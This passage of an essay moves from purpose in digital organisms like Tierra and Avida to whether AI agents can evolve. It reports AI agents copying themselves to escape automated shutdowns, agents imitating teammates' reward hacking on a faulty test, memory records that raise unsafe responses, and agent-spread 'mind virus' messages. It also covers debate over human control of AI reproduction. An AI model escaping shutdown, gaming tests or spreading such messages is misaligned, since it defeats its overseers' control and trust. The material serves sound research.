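Researchers often describe digital organisms as if they wanted something. In a diagram explaining his hyperparasite, Ray wrote that a parasite calls its host's copy procedure "with the expectation that control will return". The parasite is a program of 45 instructions and has no expectations, as Ray knew. It is less clear whether such language is only a convenient shorthand or explains something that a list of instructions leaves out.

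### An argument from the hyperparasite

The case for taking purposes seriously has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Saying that a hyperparasite captures a parasite's processor in order to copy itself is a good explanation of what it does.
2. Nothing in the hyperparasite's code represents that end.
3. So an explanation in terms of purpose can be good even when the thing it explains contains no representation of a goal.

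A hyperparasite's code refers to things such as its own beginning, end and length. Its copying loop stops when no instructions are left to copy, so one could say that the code represents a finished copy. But no instruction refers to parasites or capture. The program never checks whose processor is running it, and the same instructions run whether the processor is its own or a parasite's. Premise 2 therefore seems to hold for capture but is more debatable for copying.

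Premise 1 is harder to establish. "In order to" implies that the behaviour exists because of its result, and tracing the instruction pointer cannot show that. The jump that keeps a parasite's pointer may have spread because it brought extra copies, or it may have been a harmless change in an organism that was succeeding for other reasons. The first seems more likely, since hyperparasites drove parasites extinct and took over the soup. A direct test, which Ray did not report, would compete the hyperparasite against a version edited to return the pointer, in soups with and without parasites. If the original did better only when parasites were present, capturing their pointers would explain its advantage.

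Even if capture did spread because of its results, the conclusion follows only if naming a purpose is an explanation and not a figure of speech. Philosophers disagree about which it is.

### If the code already predicts everything

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the set time. The intentional stance treats it as an agent with beliefs and desires and predicts that it will act rationally on them. Few people could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits, but a good player can often predict it by assuming that the computer wants to win. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett argued that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable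 in this way.

One objection is that anyone who has the contents of Tierra's soup, the rules and the state of the random number generator can calculate every later step without attributing purposes to the programs.

Dennett argued in "Real Patterns" (1991) that a pattern is real if some description of it is more efficient than a complete list of its details, whether or not anyone has noticed it. His example was a set of images of black squares partly obscured by random specks. Listing every dot describes such an image perfectly, but "five black squares with some specks" is far shorter and nearly right. By this standard the hyperparasite's purpose is a real pattern. The statement "captured processors make hyperparasites" summarises the 800 or so steps needed to copy an 80-instruction program, and it applies to parasites of different lengths anywhere in the soup.

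However, the design stance gives the same prediction. It treats a hyperparasite as a device that resets the registers of any processor that enters it. Attributing beliefs and desires to the program does not improve that prediction and can even lead to wrong ones. An agent that wanted to copy itself and understood its situation would stop sending its instruction pointer through a neighbour that turned out to be a cheater, but a social hyperparasite continues to do so because its code gives it no alternative. Dennett's test therefore supports saying what the capturing jump is for, but not that the program believes or wants anything.

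Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, offers a different reply to the objection. He calls a property of a system weakly emergent if it follows from the system's parts and rules but can be derived only by simulating them step by step. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* similarly points out that many programs have outcomes nobody can predict without running them. This reply works well for whole runs, since nobody could have predicted the rise of hyperparasites from the ancestor's 80 instructions, but poorly for a single organism, because people can work out how a hyperparasite captures a processor by reading its code.

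In that case, the listing explains how capture happens, while the purpose explains why the soup filled up with programs that do it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* uses the example of a copper atom at the tip of a statue's nose. A physicist could trace the atom's path, but history and politics better explain why it is there.

### Treating the organism or selection as an agent

In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Samir Okasha (2022) asks whether attributing a goal to an organism states an objective fact, reflects an anthropomorphic bias or serves as a valuable heuristic. His earlier book examined what he calls agential thinking. The University of Bristol's notice of that book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), describes the standard case as treating an evolved organism as if it were pursuing a goal such as survival, with its traits as strategies.

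Okasha distinguishes treating an organism as an agent from treating natural selection itself as one. "The hyperparasite captures processors in order to copy itself" does the first. "Evolution found a way to defeat the parasites" does the second, and is much harder to defend. Hyperparasites spread because they left more copies, and the parasites' extinction was a consequence. Through the same process, cheaters later invaded communities of cooperators, and in two of Ray's long runs whole communities apparently went extinct. It is hard to name a goal that all these outcomes served.

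Treating an organism as an agent also requires what Okasha calls unity of purpose. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this means there must be a single biological point of view, normally that of increasing the organism's fitness. Organisms usually meet this condition, while genes and groups meet it less readily. A hyperparasite meets it well because the parts of its code work together to produce copies. A captured parasite fails to meet it because its code could still make parasites but its processor is making hyperparasites, so the question of what "the parasite" is doing, or why, no longer has a single answer.

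Another objection is that the purpose exists only in the observer's mind. Okasha's heuristic use of agency is compatible with this. *Concepts of agency in biology*, a summary of a later paper of his, notes that treating organisms as if they were agents leaves open whether they really are. According to *Agential thinking*, Peter Godfrey-Smith accused biologists who reason this way of "Darwinian paranoia". Dennett replied that Godfrey-Smith had given neither illuminating examples nor an extended argument against a useful habit.

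Gardner (2019) defends the habit as a scientific tool. People solve some logical problems much more easily when the problems are about agents with goals. He argues that biologists who think of organisms this way are more likely to notice interesting patterns and can more easily derive testable predictions. This is a good reason to use the language, but a way of thinking can be useful without being true of its subject, so Gardner's defence is too weak to support the argument from the hyperparasite.

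Babcock and McShea (2024) hold in *Agency as Internal Control* that goal-directedness comes from fields external to the thing that has the goal. They treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on the number and depth of such fields inside the agent. Their account also doesn't require the agent to represent its goal. But a hyperparasite would presumably have very little agency, because it is a short sequence of instructions with little internal hierarchy.

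*Biological agency* rejects as unsound the claim by some biologists and philosophers that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency. Tierra is a clear counterexample to any general claim of that kind, because every step its organisms take has a mechanical explanation, whatever purposes they may have.

### What is new depends on the model

Ray relied on an account of emergence by Peter Cariani, who studied adaptive devices such as robots. On this account, something has emerged when a system changes so much that an observer's model of its behavior no longer describes it. Cariani distinguished three kinds of emergence. Syntactic emergence involves new computations, semantic emergence gives symbols new connections to the world through sensing or acting, and pragmatic emergence, which he ranked highest, involves new criteria for success.

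Ray argued that Tierra showed syntactic, semantic and pragmatic change. He counted any change in the organisms' working code as syntactic. His semantic example came from a run in which organisms evolved without a template at their end. They found the template at their beginning and another in the middle, subtracted one address from the other and doubled the result to get their length. Ray said that the middle template had come to "mean" the centre, because the calculation treated it that way. His pragmatic example was the emergence of exploitation. At first an organism's success depended only on how efficiently it copied itself under the slicer and reaper, but once parasites existed, it also depended on how well the organism exploited others or avoided being exploited.

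Cariani might not have accepted all of this. He thought semantic operations should link symbols to the physical world, and Ray acknowledged that Tierra has no such link. Ray therefore treated the soup as the organisms' physical world, although the soup is part of a computation. Cariani's thesis, *On the Design of Devices with Emergent Semantic Functions*, distinguishes emergence relative to a model from computational emergence and criticises purely computational ways of generating new functions.

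If emergence is defined by an observer's model, it also depends on how good that model is. Ray did not expect the first parasite, but someone who had noticed that two of the ancestor's templates differed by one bit might have predicted it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* treats surprise as part of the experimenter's subjective experience and warns that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know the explanation.

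The change in what made organisms successful happened whether or not anyone expected it, and it separated the organisms' criteria for success from their designer's. Ray quoted Cariani's remark that devices with pragmatic emergence would not be useful for our purposes, because their standards of success might diverge from ours. But Cariani's account provides no way to tell whether a particular behaviour persists because it meets those standards or by accident.

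### Measuring what persists because it is useful

Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, tried to answer this question by measurement. They distinguish functional behaviour, which benefits an organism, from goal-directed behaviour, which occurs *because* it benefits the organism.

Bedau and Packard simulated a population of bugs looking for food on a 128 by 128 grid. Each bug had a table of 1,024 entries, one for every combination of food levels it could detect in five neighbouring squares, and each entry determined how far and in what direction the bug moved. The researchers attached a counter to every entry. The counter rose by one whenever the bug used the entry, passed to the bug's offspring with the entry, and returned to zero if the entry mutated. Moving used up food, so an entry that had been used many times and still survived in the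 population had probably led bugs to at least as much food as its moves consumed.

Useless entries could still survive for a while, so Bedau and Packard set a threshold, *u*<sub>0</sub>, that few of them reached. If *P*(*t*, *u*) is the proportion of entries in the whole population that bugs have used at least *u* times by time *t*, evolutionary activity is

*A*(*t*) = −∂*P*(*t*, *u*) / ∂*u*, measured at *u* = *u*<sub>0</sub>

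This is roughly the proportion of entries whose counters are at the threshold at that moment, since uses are counted in whole numbers. Bedau and Packard used a threshold of 75. When a group of useful new entries spread, their counters rose together, and activity peaked as the counters passed 75.

Bedau and Packard argue that such groups show goal-directed behaviour without minds. The bugs are not aware of any goal, and evolution has no plan for them. An entry exists now because it benefited earlier bugs, so the future does not cause the present. They answer the objection that "benefit" is subjective by arguing that an organism's ability to survive and reproduce is an objective measure of its welfare. Their account also answers the charge that purposes exist only in the observer's mind better than Dennett's reply does, since whether a behaviour spread because of its results is a historical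 fact that does not depend on an observer.

A genotype can still persist by luck. Bedau and Brown (1999), in *Visualizing Evolutionary Activity of Genotypes*, tested for this in Evita, a system like Tierra except that programs cannot run each other's code. They measured each genotype's activity by adding up its share of the population over time. They then ran a neutral version with the same reproduction and mutation rates, in which the programs that reproduced were chosen at random. Excluding the ancestor, the highest totals in Evita were about a thousand times those in the neutral version, which is strong evidence that selection rather than luck kept the leading genotypes going.

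It does not show what any particular instruction was for. A genotype's total includes useless instructions that came along with useful ones, and Bedau and Packard warn that counting the wrong units can give false results. Evita also excluded parasites, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about hyperparasites. To study those, researchers would need to count how often parasites' processors ran the capturing jump and compare organisms with and without that jump.

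An individual program's behaviour can have a purpose even though the history that gives it that purpose belongs to a lineage. No individual hyperparasite discovered that capturing processors was useful, and Bedau and Packard accept that biological goal-directedness develops over many generations, whereas the mental kind develops within one lifetime. But the lineage's history explains why an individual hyperparasite has the capturing code, and that individual runs the code and gains the extra copies. Similarly, a person's heart has the function of pumping blood, although it has that function because of how hearts evolved.

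The objection is stronger against the word "strategy". Hyperparasites have no strategies if a strategy must be something that an individual could reconsider. But in game theory a strategy can be any fixed rule for acting, and a hyperparasite has one in that sense.

### An accident, an ancestor and an edited warrior

The first 0045aaa parasite in Tierra ran a neighbour's copy procedure and benefited immediately. The behaviour came from a flipped bit, not from any earlier success, so on Bedau and Packard's account it was functional but not yet goal-directed. It became goal-directed in later parasites, which existed because their ancestors had reproduced this way. Two parasites with identical code could therefore differ in whether their behaviour had a purpose, and both kinds could be in the soup at once if the same mutation happened again.

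This seems strange if we attribute purposes to predict behaviour, and Dennett's approach would treat the two parasites alike. It is more reasonable if we attribute them to explain why a behaviour exists, but even then there is no sharp boundary. The first parasite's offspring already existed because a call had succeeded, and any minimum number of generations would be arbitrary.

Tierra's ancestor raises a different problem because Ray intended it to copy itself. He had that goal in mind, even though the program contained no representation of it, so the ancestor can't support the argument's conclusion. Its descendants kept the copying code because mutants that lost it and found no host left no offspring. The same instructions first served Ray's purpose and then acquired one through selection. The second purpose could outlast the first, because the programs would have gone on multiplying long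 after Ray had finished testing the simulator.

The warriors in Digital Red Queen are closer to the ancestor than to the hyperparasite. The prompts asked a language model to improve the warriors, so the goal was stated outside the warrior, whether or not the model had a goal of its own. The search also selected warriors by score, so their instructions have both a designer of sorts and a history of selection. Similar code can have different purposes, depending on what led to its selection. A copying loop in a warrior is there to win battles, since its copies do not pass to the next generation, while the same kind of loop in Tierra is there because it leaves descendants.

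### The organisms that played dead

One striking apparent strategy in Avida worked against an experimenter's controls. Charles Ofria, one of the system's creators, was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. They could become more robust to harmful mutations, or they could perform rewarded calculations, which made them run and reproduce faster. Ofria wanted to study robustness alone, so he tried to stop reproduction from getting any faster.

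Whenever a mutation occurred, Ofria had Avida pause and run the mutant in a separate test environment. The system eliminated any mutant that reproduced faster there than its parent and left the others in the population. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, reproduction rates stayed constant at first and then, to Ofria's confusion, began to rise.

Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them. A fast mutant therefore did not reproduce during the test, passed it, and then reproduced quickly in the population, where the inputs varied. The collection describes this as "playing dead" in front of what amounted to a predator.

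Ofria first responded by giving the test the same random distribution of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but reproduction rates kept rising. Organisms now performed the rewarded calculations only some of the time, at random. An organism that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then reproduce faster in the population. This could succeed because Ofria tested only new mutants. Offspring without further mutations faced no test, so a lineage could soon make up for the half lost to testing.

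The method that finally worked tracked reproduction rates along each line of descent and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors. It probably worked because it no longer relied on the organisms' behaviour in a separate environment.

No individual organism needed to change tactics when Ofria changed the inputs. Stopping at particular numbers no longer protected fast mutants, and the lineages that got through the test were those that performed calculations irregularly. Even so, as Gardner would expect, Ofria might have foreseen this if he had imagined an opponent and asked how else a fast organism could pass the test.

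"Deception" fits the first trick better than the second. In everyday use the word implies an intention to cause a false belief, but the organisms had no such intention and the testing software had no beliefs. Ofria did have a false belief for a while, but the organisms gained by escaping elimination, not by misleading him. Biologists use the word more loosely, for signals that evolved because they make a receiver respond in a way that benefits the sender but not the receiver. Stopping in the test roughly meets that definition, with the software as the receiver. Performing calculations irregularly does not, because it exploited a weak test without sending a false signal. The organisms followed the same rule in the test as in the population, and some escaped elimination by luck.

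Another case in the same collection fits the biological meaning more closely. Researchers evolved small robots with blue lights and rewarded them for finding food and avoiding poison. After some robots evolved to treat blue light as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to light up beside the poison. This signal exploited a response that had evolved because it was useful.

These accounts are researchers' recollections, not controlled experiments. The organisers asked for stories on mailing lists and chose 32 of 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, so the cases are bound to be unusually striking. Ofria's account doesn't give the number of runs or explain how the organisms' code responded to the fixed inputs. His successive fixes are better evidence than a single surprising story, because changing the test changed how organisms got past it. Researchers would need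 to run many populations with fixed test inputs and many with random ones to find out how often playing dead evolves.

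## Whether self-copying software and AI systems can evolve in this way

Avida's organisms could get past Ofria's tests because they met all four conditions for evolution: replication, heredity, variation and differences in reproduction. Computer viruses copy themselves on ordinary computers, and some AI systems have done so in experiments, but a program can replicate without meeting the other three conditions.

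### Viruses and worms

A computer virus puts copies of itself into other programs or documents, while a worm sends copies across a network. In his 1991 paper, Ray grouped both with Core War programs as capable of self-replication "but fortunately, not evolution", and he thought they were unlikely ever to evolve.

For most malware, he seems to have been right. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011), in *Darwin Inside the Machines*, report that attackers created more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007. As far as they knew, people had engineered all the new viruses. Many viruses do change as they spread, because their programmers included code that disguises each copy. But the copies all still behave the same way, so a defence that recognises their behaviour works against every one of them.

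Selection acts on malware. Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, argues that antivirus software, competition and changes in computing have led some types of malware to replace others, much as one community of plants replaces another on cleared land. However, the new types came mainly from programmers, who may have borrowed ideas from older malware, rather than from copying errors.

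Such errors rarely help because machine code breaks easily. According to Iliopoulos and colleagues, the code of ordinary PCs tolerates only a fraction of a percent of random changes. Research on digital organisms suggests that complex functions evolve best when 10% to 40% of mutations are harmless.

Macro viruses are a partial exception. They are written as macros, small programs stored inside documents such as Microsoft Word files, and they spread widely in the 1990s. In *Mushy Mutating Macros*, Chess compares machine-code viruses to eggshells and macro viruses to lumps of clay. A macro virus can often survive considerable damage because it contains comments, several copies of its spreading code and long sections that rarely run. Chess counted more than 70 variants of one virus, NPAD, nearly all of them caused by copying errors. About half of NPAD's 100 lines had nothing to do with spreading.

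Other macro viruses lost code and went on replicating. Bontchev's *Macro Virus Identification Problems* describes a virus called Rapi with a bug that sometimes left out some of its macros during copying. The reduced virus soon lost more, then stabilised with three macros in an infected document instead of seven. Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2015), a reprint of a 1999 article, calls this "devolving". Rapi shrank because of its bug, whereas Spiegelman's RNA shrank because shorter molecules reproduced faster. Neither account of Rapi reports that its smaller versions spread any better.

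Macro viruses could also pick up macros from other viruses or from harmless software on the same computer. Antivirus software created at least one new variant by removing only half of a virus called Dzt and leaving behind a half that could spread alone. According to *The "Pros" and "Cons" of WordBasic Virus Upconversion*, Microsoft's Office 97 created more variants when it converted old macros to a new language.

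Chess gave a hypothetical example of how selection could act on such accidents. If antivirus software recognised only one of Dzt's two macros, a copy that had lost that macro would escape detection and outlast the original. Iliopoulos and colleagues cite a real variant of the CIH virus that probably had the same kind of advantage, because a random corruption hid it from most scanners but left it able to replicate.

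Ray's judgement was therefore too strong for macro viruses, which became common only after he wrote. These viruses passed on accidental changes, some of which could affect their survival. But the known accidental changes only damaged, removed or recombined code that people had written, and none built a complex new function. Chess expected people to keep writing the most significant new viruses. Iliopoulos and colleagues thought someone could design malware that evolves, but the only attempts they knew of had failed.

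### AI systems that copy themselves

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program, often called scaffolding, that lets the model run commands and receive the results. The model is mostly a large file of numbers, called weights, set by training. To reproduce independently, an agent has to get both the weights and the scaffolding onto another machine and start them running.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested whether 32 AI systems could copy themselves when told to. A system succeeded if it made a separate, running copy that had the same functions and responded to queries. Each system had ten attempts, with no help or instructions on how to proceed.

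Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded, including some with only 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a personal computer. Success rates rose with model size, from 10% at 14 billion weights to 70% at 123 billion. The researchers mainly chose models whose weights anyone can download. If an agent relies on a model that runs on a company's server, its copies stop working when the company turns the server off.

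The set-up gave the agents an important advantage because they had access to the target machine from the start, as Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They also note that earlier work had not shown a copy making further copies. Evolution depends on this further copying, and Bontchev likewise did not count a set of macros as a virus if it could copy itself only once. In their own study, Air and colleagues found that some AI models could replicate without being given this access, and that some of the copies could replicate in turn.

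Pan and colleagues told their systems to replicate. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead told agents to keep a service available while an automated process, rather like Tierra's reaper, kept shutting down running copies of it. To complete the task, an agent had to set up a separate installation that the process would not shut down.

They tested 21 models, counting different settings of the same model separately. Fourteen never completed the task, while the most successful, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 70% of runs. Starting extra copies without escaping the shutdowns was much easier, and 18 of the 21 started at least one in some runs. Some started far more than they needed. The models date from 2024 to mid-2025, so these results probably understate what current ones can do.

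Liu and colleagues' agents only had to issue a command, and the software that managed the machines did the copying. An agent based on a proprietary model such as Claude would presumably still have depended on the company's server, so its copies would not have been independent in Pan and colleagues' sense.

Even a high success rate does not guarantee a growing population, because each system must make more than one working copy, on average, before somebody removes it. Suppose that each system tries to copy itself once, succeeds 70% of the time and passes on the same ability. It leaves 0.7 copies on average, those leave 0.49, and the line dies out after an average of about 2.3 copies in total. If each system tries twice, it leaves 1.4 copies on average and the line can grow.

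### What a copy inherits

Computers normally copy files exactly, so a copied model has the same weights as the original. This is nearly perfect heredity, but like the copying of MICE in Core War, it provides no variation for selection to act on. Heritable differences have to come from something other than copying. Fine-tuning (further training) changes the weights, and an agent's behaviour can also change with the instructions in its prompt, the notes it keeps as a memory, and the tools it writes or downloads.

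Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that change these parts themselves, and called changes with undesirable results "misevolution". In one experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds working on software problems and summarising the strategies it had used, while its weights stayed the same. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the experiment, but only 54.4% with the summaries in its prompt. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

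Models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves also became less safe. The decline was gradual in the two models that researchers tracked through 200 steps of this training. Agents that searched public code collections for tools failed to reject malicious tools nearly 93% of the time. These agents could acquire new code without inheriting it, like the macro viruses that picked up other programs' macros.

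Liu and colleagues later gave 11 newer models records of past cases in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, such as offering refunds that customers had not requested. In customer service, ten of the models gave unsafe responses at least 90% of the time with these records, compared with at most 10% without them. The eleventh, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe responses in any of the four fields tested. Because the researchers designed the records, the experiment shows how strongly such memories can affect behaviour but not how often agents would form them on their own.

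In these experiments, each agent changed in response to its own experience, as an animal does when it learns. Despite its name, this misevolution was not evolution by natural selection, because there was no population of agents leaving different numbers of offspring. An animal's genes do not carry what it has learned, but an agent's memory and tools can be copied along with it. If agents copied themselves this way, their offspring would inherit acquired changes.

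Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that such changes can carry over to a different model. They let agents rewrite their own instruction files for 48 hours while using Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They then tested one agent's rewritten file with the same model and three others. Hidden instructions on web pages tricked each of the four models less often, with success rates falling by 3 to 20 percentage points. There were only 30 test cases, so the smallest drop was a single case. Many popular posts on Moltbook were about safety, which may explain the improvement.

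### Edits that keep a program working

Iliopoulos and colleagues suggested that evolving software could get around brittleness by borrowing whole functions from other programs instead of changing its own instructions at random. Adding a function that already works is much more likely to leave the rest of the program intact than a random change is.

A language model can change several lines together, as in Digital Red Queen, and an agent can also run the edited program and correct its mistakes.

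Suppose a new feature needs three changes, and the program has to keep working after each one. If 0.5% of random changes leave it working, three in a row will do so about once in 8 million attempts. If 20% of a language model's edits leave it working, three in a row will do so about once in 125 attempts. These percentages are only illustrative, and a program that still works is not necessarily better, but selection would have far more working variants to act on if a language model made the changes.

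A model can revise its prompts, tools and scaffolding more easily than its weights. It cannot edit billions of numbers as it would a page of code, and changing them by training takes data and a lot of computing power. The edits are also not random, so a successful design may owe more to knowledge already in the model than to selection. Evolution can still occur, since Lewontin's principles do not require variation to be random, but it is harder to tell how much selection has contributed.

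### Texts that use agents to spread

The closest current counterpart to a Tierra parasite may be text that leads an AI agent to adopt an idea and pass it on to other agents. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied such messages. A message of this kind cannot copy itself and depends on an agent's ability to write, much as the parasite 0045aaa depended on its host's copy procedure.

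In one set of experiments, the researchers followed messages through chains of up to ten meetings between agents. After each meeting, an agent kept only what it had saved in its files. Many messages kept spreading but lost their original content, because agents reworded them and mixed them with instructions they already had. One message that began by promoting AI rights ended as a general appeal for minds to take one another seriously. Messages that included instructions to copy them exactly could preserve their content better.

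These texts replicated and varied, but their heredity was often weak. The researchers did most of the selecting, by keeping the highest-scoring versions that a language model wrote. Some selection was also implicit within the chains, where a version that more agents adopted had more chances to continue. Papadopoulos and colleagues attributed the changes in content to rewording and blending, and did not test whether selection contributed. They found that a short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all the spread, and judged the risk "real but currently limited".

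### Imitation and selection

A behaviour can also spread through a group of agents without any of them reproducing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming tasks with one wrong test, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests, and agents could report the problem instead. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone.

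Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their members' earlier work. When agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of them cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

In another experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

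The cheating spread because agents saw examples of it. The cheaters produced no new agents, and every agent's weights stayed the same, although a graph of these results would look much like one of a successful mutant spreading through a population. Even without an example of cheating, 14% of agents cheated when they saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test.

Vaid also tested whether cheating continued on a new problem when the shared record was empty. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The notes therefore passed on little of the behaviour, unlike the strategy summaries in Shao and colleagues' experiment.

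Imitation could become a form of heredity if developers trained new models on work that included accepted cheats. Vaid did not test this and describes the possible lasting effects as an open problem.

Imitation is harder to measure outside an experiment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which undesired behaviours seem to have spread among agents through a message board. But the agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the messages influenced them. Vaid avoided this problem by controlling which agents saw a cheat.

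For now, people largely decide which AI systems multiply. Companies choose which models to develop and release, and users choose which to run. This is imposed selection, though it can favour traits nobody wanted, as Ofria's tests did in Avida. Implicit selection would need systems that keep copying themselves without anyone choosing them, and that differ in ways that affect how many of their copies survive. The replication tests by Pan and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues measured whether individual systems could make copies, but did not let different lines of copies compete over many generations.

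| Condition | Tierra | Viruses and worms | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Organisms copy themselves, some by using a neighbour's code | They copy themselves on real computers | Some can copy themselves in tests, and some of those copies can do the same |
| Heredity | Offspring inherit their parent's code, including most errors | Copies keep the same functions; some macro viruses also pass on accidental changes | Copied weights are identical; copied prompts, memories and tools can pass on acquired changes, but not reliably |
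| Variation | Random errors and mixing of code | People write nearly all of it; accidents matter mainly in macro viruses | Fine-tuning and changes to prompts, memories and tools, including edits by language models |
| Differences in reproduction | Implicit selection, under Ray's rules for processor time and death | Antivirus software and changes in computing favour some types over others | Mostly imposed selection by companies and users; little evidence of implicit selection among self-copying agents |

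## The dispute over evolvable AI

People still choose which AI systems multiply, but under pressure from rivals. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that this pressure will favour systems that spread at people's expense. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have since debated this claim, and some cite Tierra and Avida as evidence.

### Why competition might favour selfish AI

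Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, reasons from two premises to a conclusion.

1. Natural selection may come to dominate AI development, because competition between companies and between countries weakens safety measures.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and AI development lacks the special conditions in which it produces altruism.
3. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

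Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others. This definition does not require intent, so Tierra's parasites would count as selfish.

Hendrycks supports the first premise by loosely applying Lewontin's principles. New systems only have to resemble earlier ones, as they do when developers reuse a design or imitate a rival's product. Web browsers have also evolved in this sense.

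Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will adopt agents like it. A careful developer therefore can't solve the problem alone.

On the second premise, Hendrycks notes that animals mostly help relatives or others who will return the favour. He doubts that either reason would lead AI systems to help people once the systems surpass people and no longer need them.

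### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the evolutionary argument in a *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) paper on evolvable AI, meaning AI systems whose parts, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, contrasts a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, with an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. Avida falls between the two because it combines imposed and implicit selection.

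Tierra is one of the paper's main examples of an ecosystem. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, Müller and colleagues treat its parasites, hyperparasites and cheats as evidence that selfish behaviour is the default when replicators with heritable differences compete in an ecosystem. They cite Avida to show that conflict between hosts and parasites can produce complex functions. They also argue that AI might become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals far more complex than itself.

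Müller and colleagues give two reasons why breeders might lose control. Farmers have bred cows to give more milk, which doesn't help a cow escape, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help them escape. And any imperfect control of reproduction favours variants that get round it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that central human control of AI reproduction must therefore be "absolute and complete". In practice, a person would have to approve any step a system took to deploy or host itself. Developers would also have to record where merged models and any adapters (small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour) came from.

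The comparison with antibiotics is strongest for large populations. Suppose 1,000 AI systems escape, each leaves an average of 0.5 working copies before somebody removes it, and one copy in a million has a change that lets it avoid removal. The escaped systems will leave about 1,000 copies in total before they die out, so the chance that any copy has the change is about 0.1%. If a billion systems escaped, about 1,000 copies would have it. Imperfect control can therefore succeed if it starts early. But systems that deliberately rewrote their own code might find ways to avoid removal far more often than once in a million copies.

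### The domestication argument

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already answered Hendrycks. They accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the same conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from mating. The philosophers call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control.

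This is a strong objection to the argument as Hendrycks stated it. His first premise is plausible if "natural selection" includes breeding and consumer choice, but his second premise describes selection that nobody directs. In an appendix, he set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. The difference strongly affects which traits spread, although it does not affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold.

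*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) draws a similar conclusion, arguing that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive or sycophantic rather than dominant. It warns that a chatbot will confirm its users' unrealistic beliefs. Boudry and Friederich also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal just as people have bred dogs to fight.

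Boudry and Friederich reply to the point about competition with the examples of aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer in competitive markets. Airlines that neglect safety lose customers, and regulators set minimum standards. But a flaw in an AI system, unlike a plane crash, can stay hidden for a long time. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its developers do not fully understand how it works. They argue that neither difficulty makes selection blind in the way that favours selfishness.

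Müller and colleagues object that nobody controls reproduction centrally when anyone can download a model's weights, modify them and share the result. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that this is still breeding, even when many people do it. Thousands of farmers produced medieval crop varieties without a central plan.

Boudry is right that a model does not reproduce by itself just because many people copy it. But Müller and colleagues point out that later users may select for traits the original developer tried to remove, such as the ability to evade filters. Boudry attributes the resulting harm to the people who chose those traits. This identifies who is responsible but does not reduce the harm.

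The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which a language model rewrites coding agents and tests the new versions. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry notes that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring, so this is still imposed selection.

### Whether breeders can favour deception

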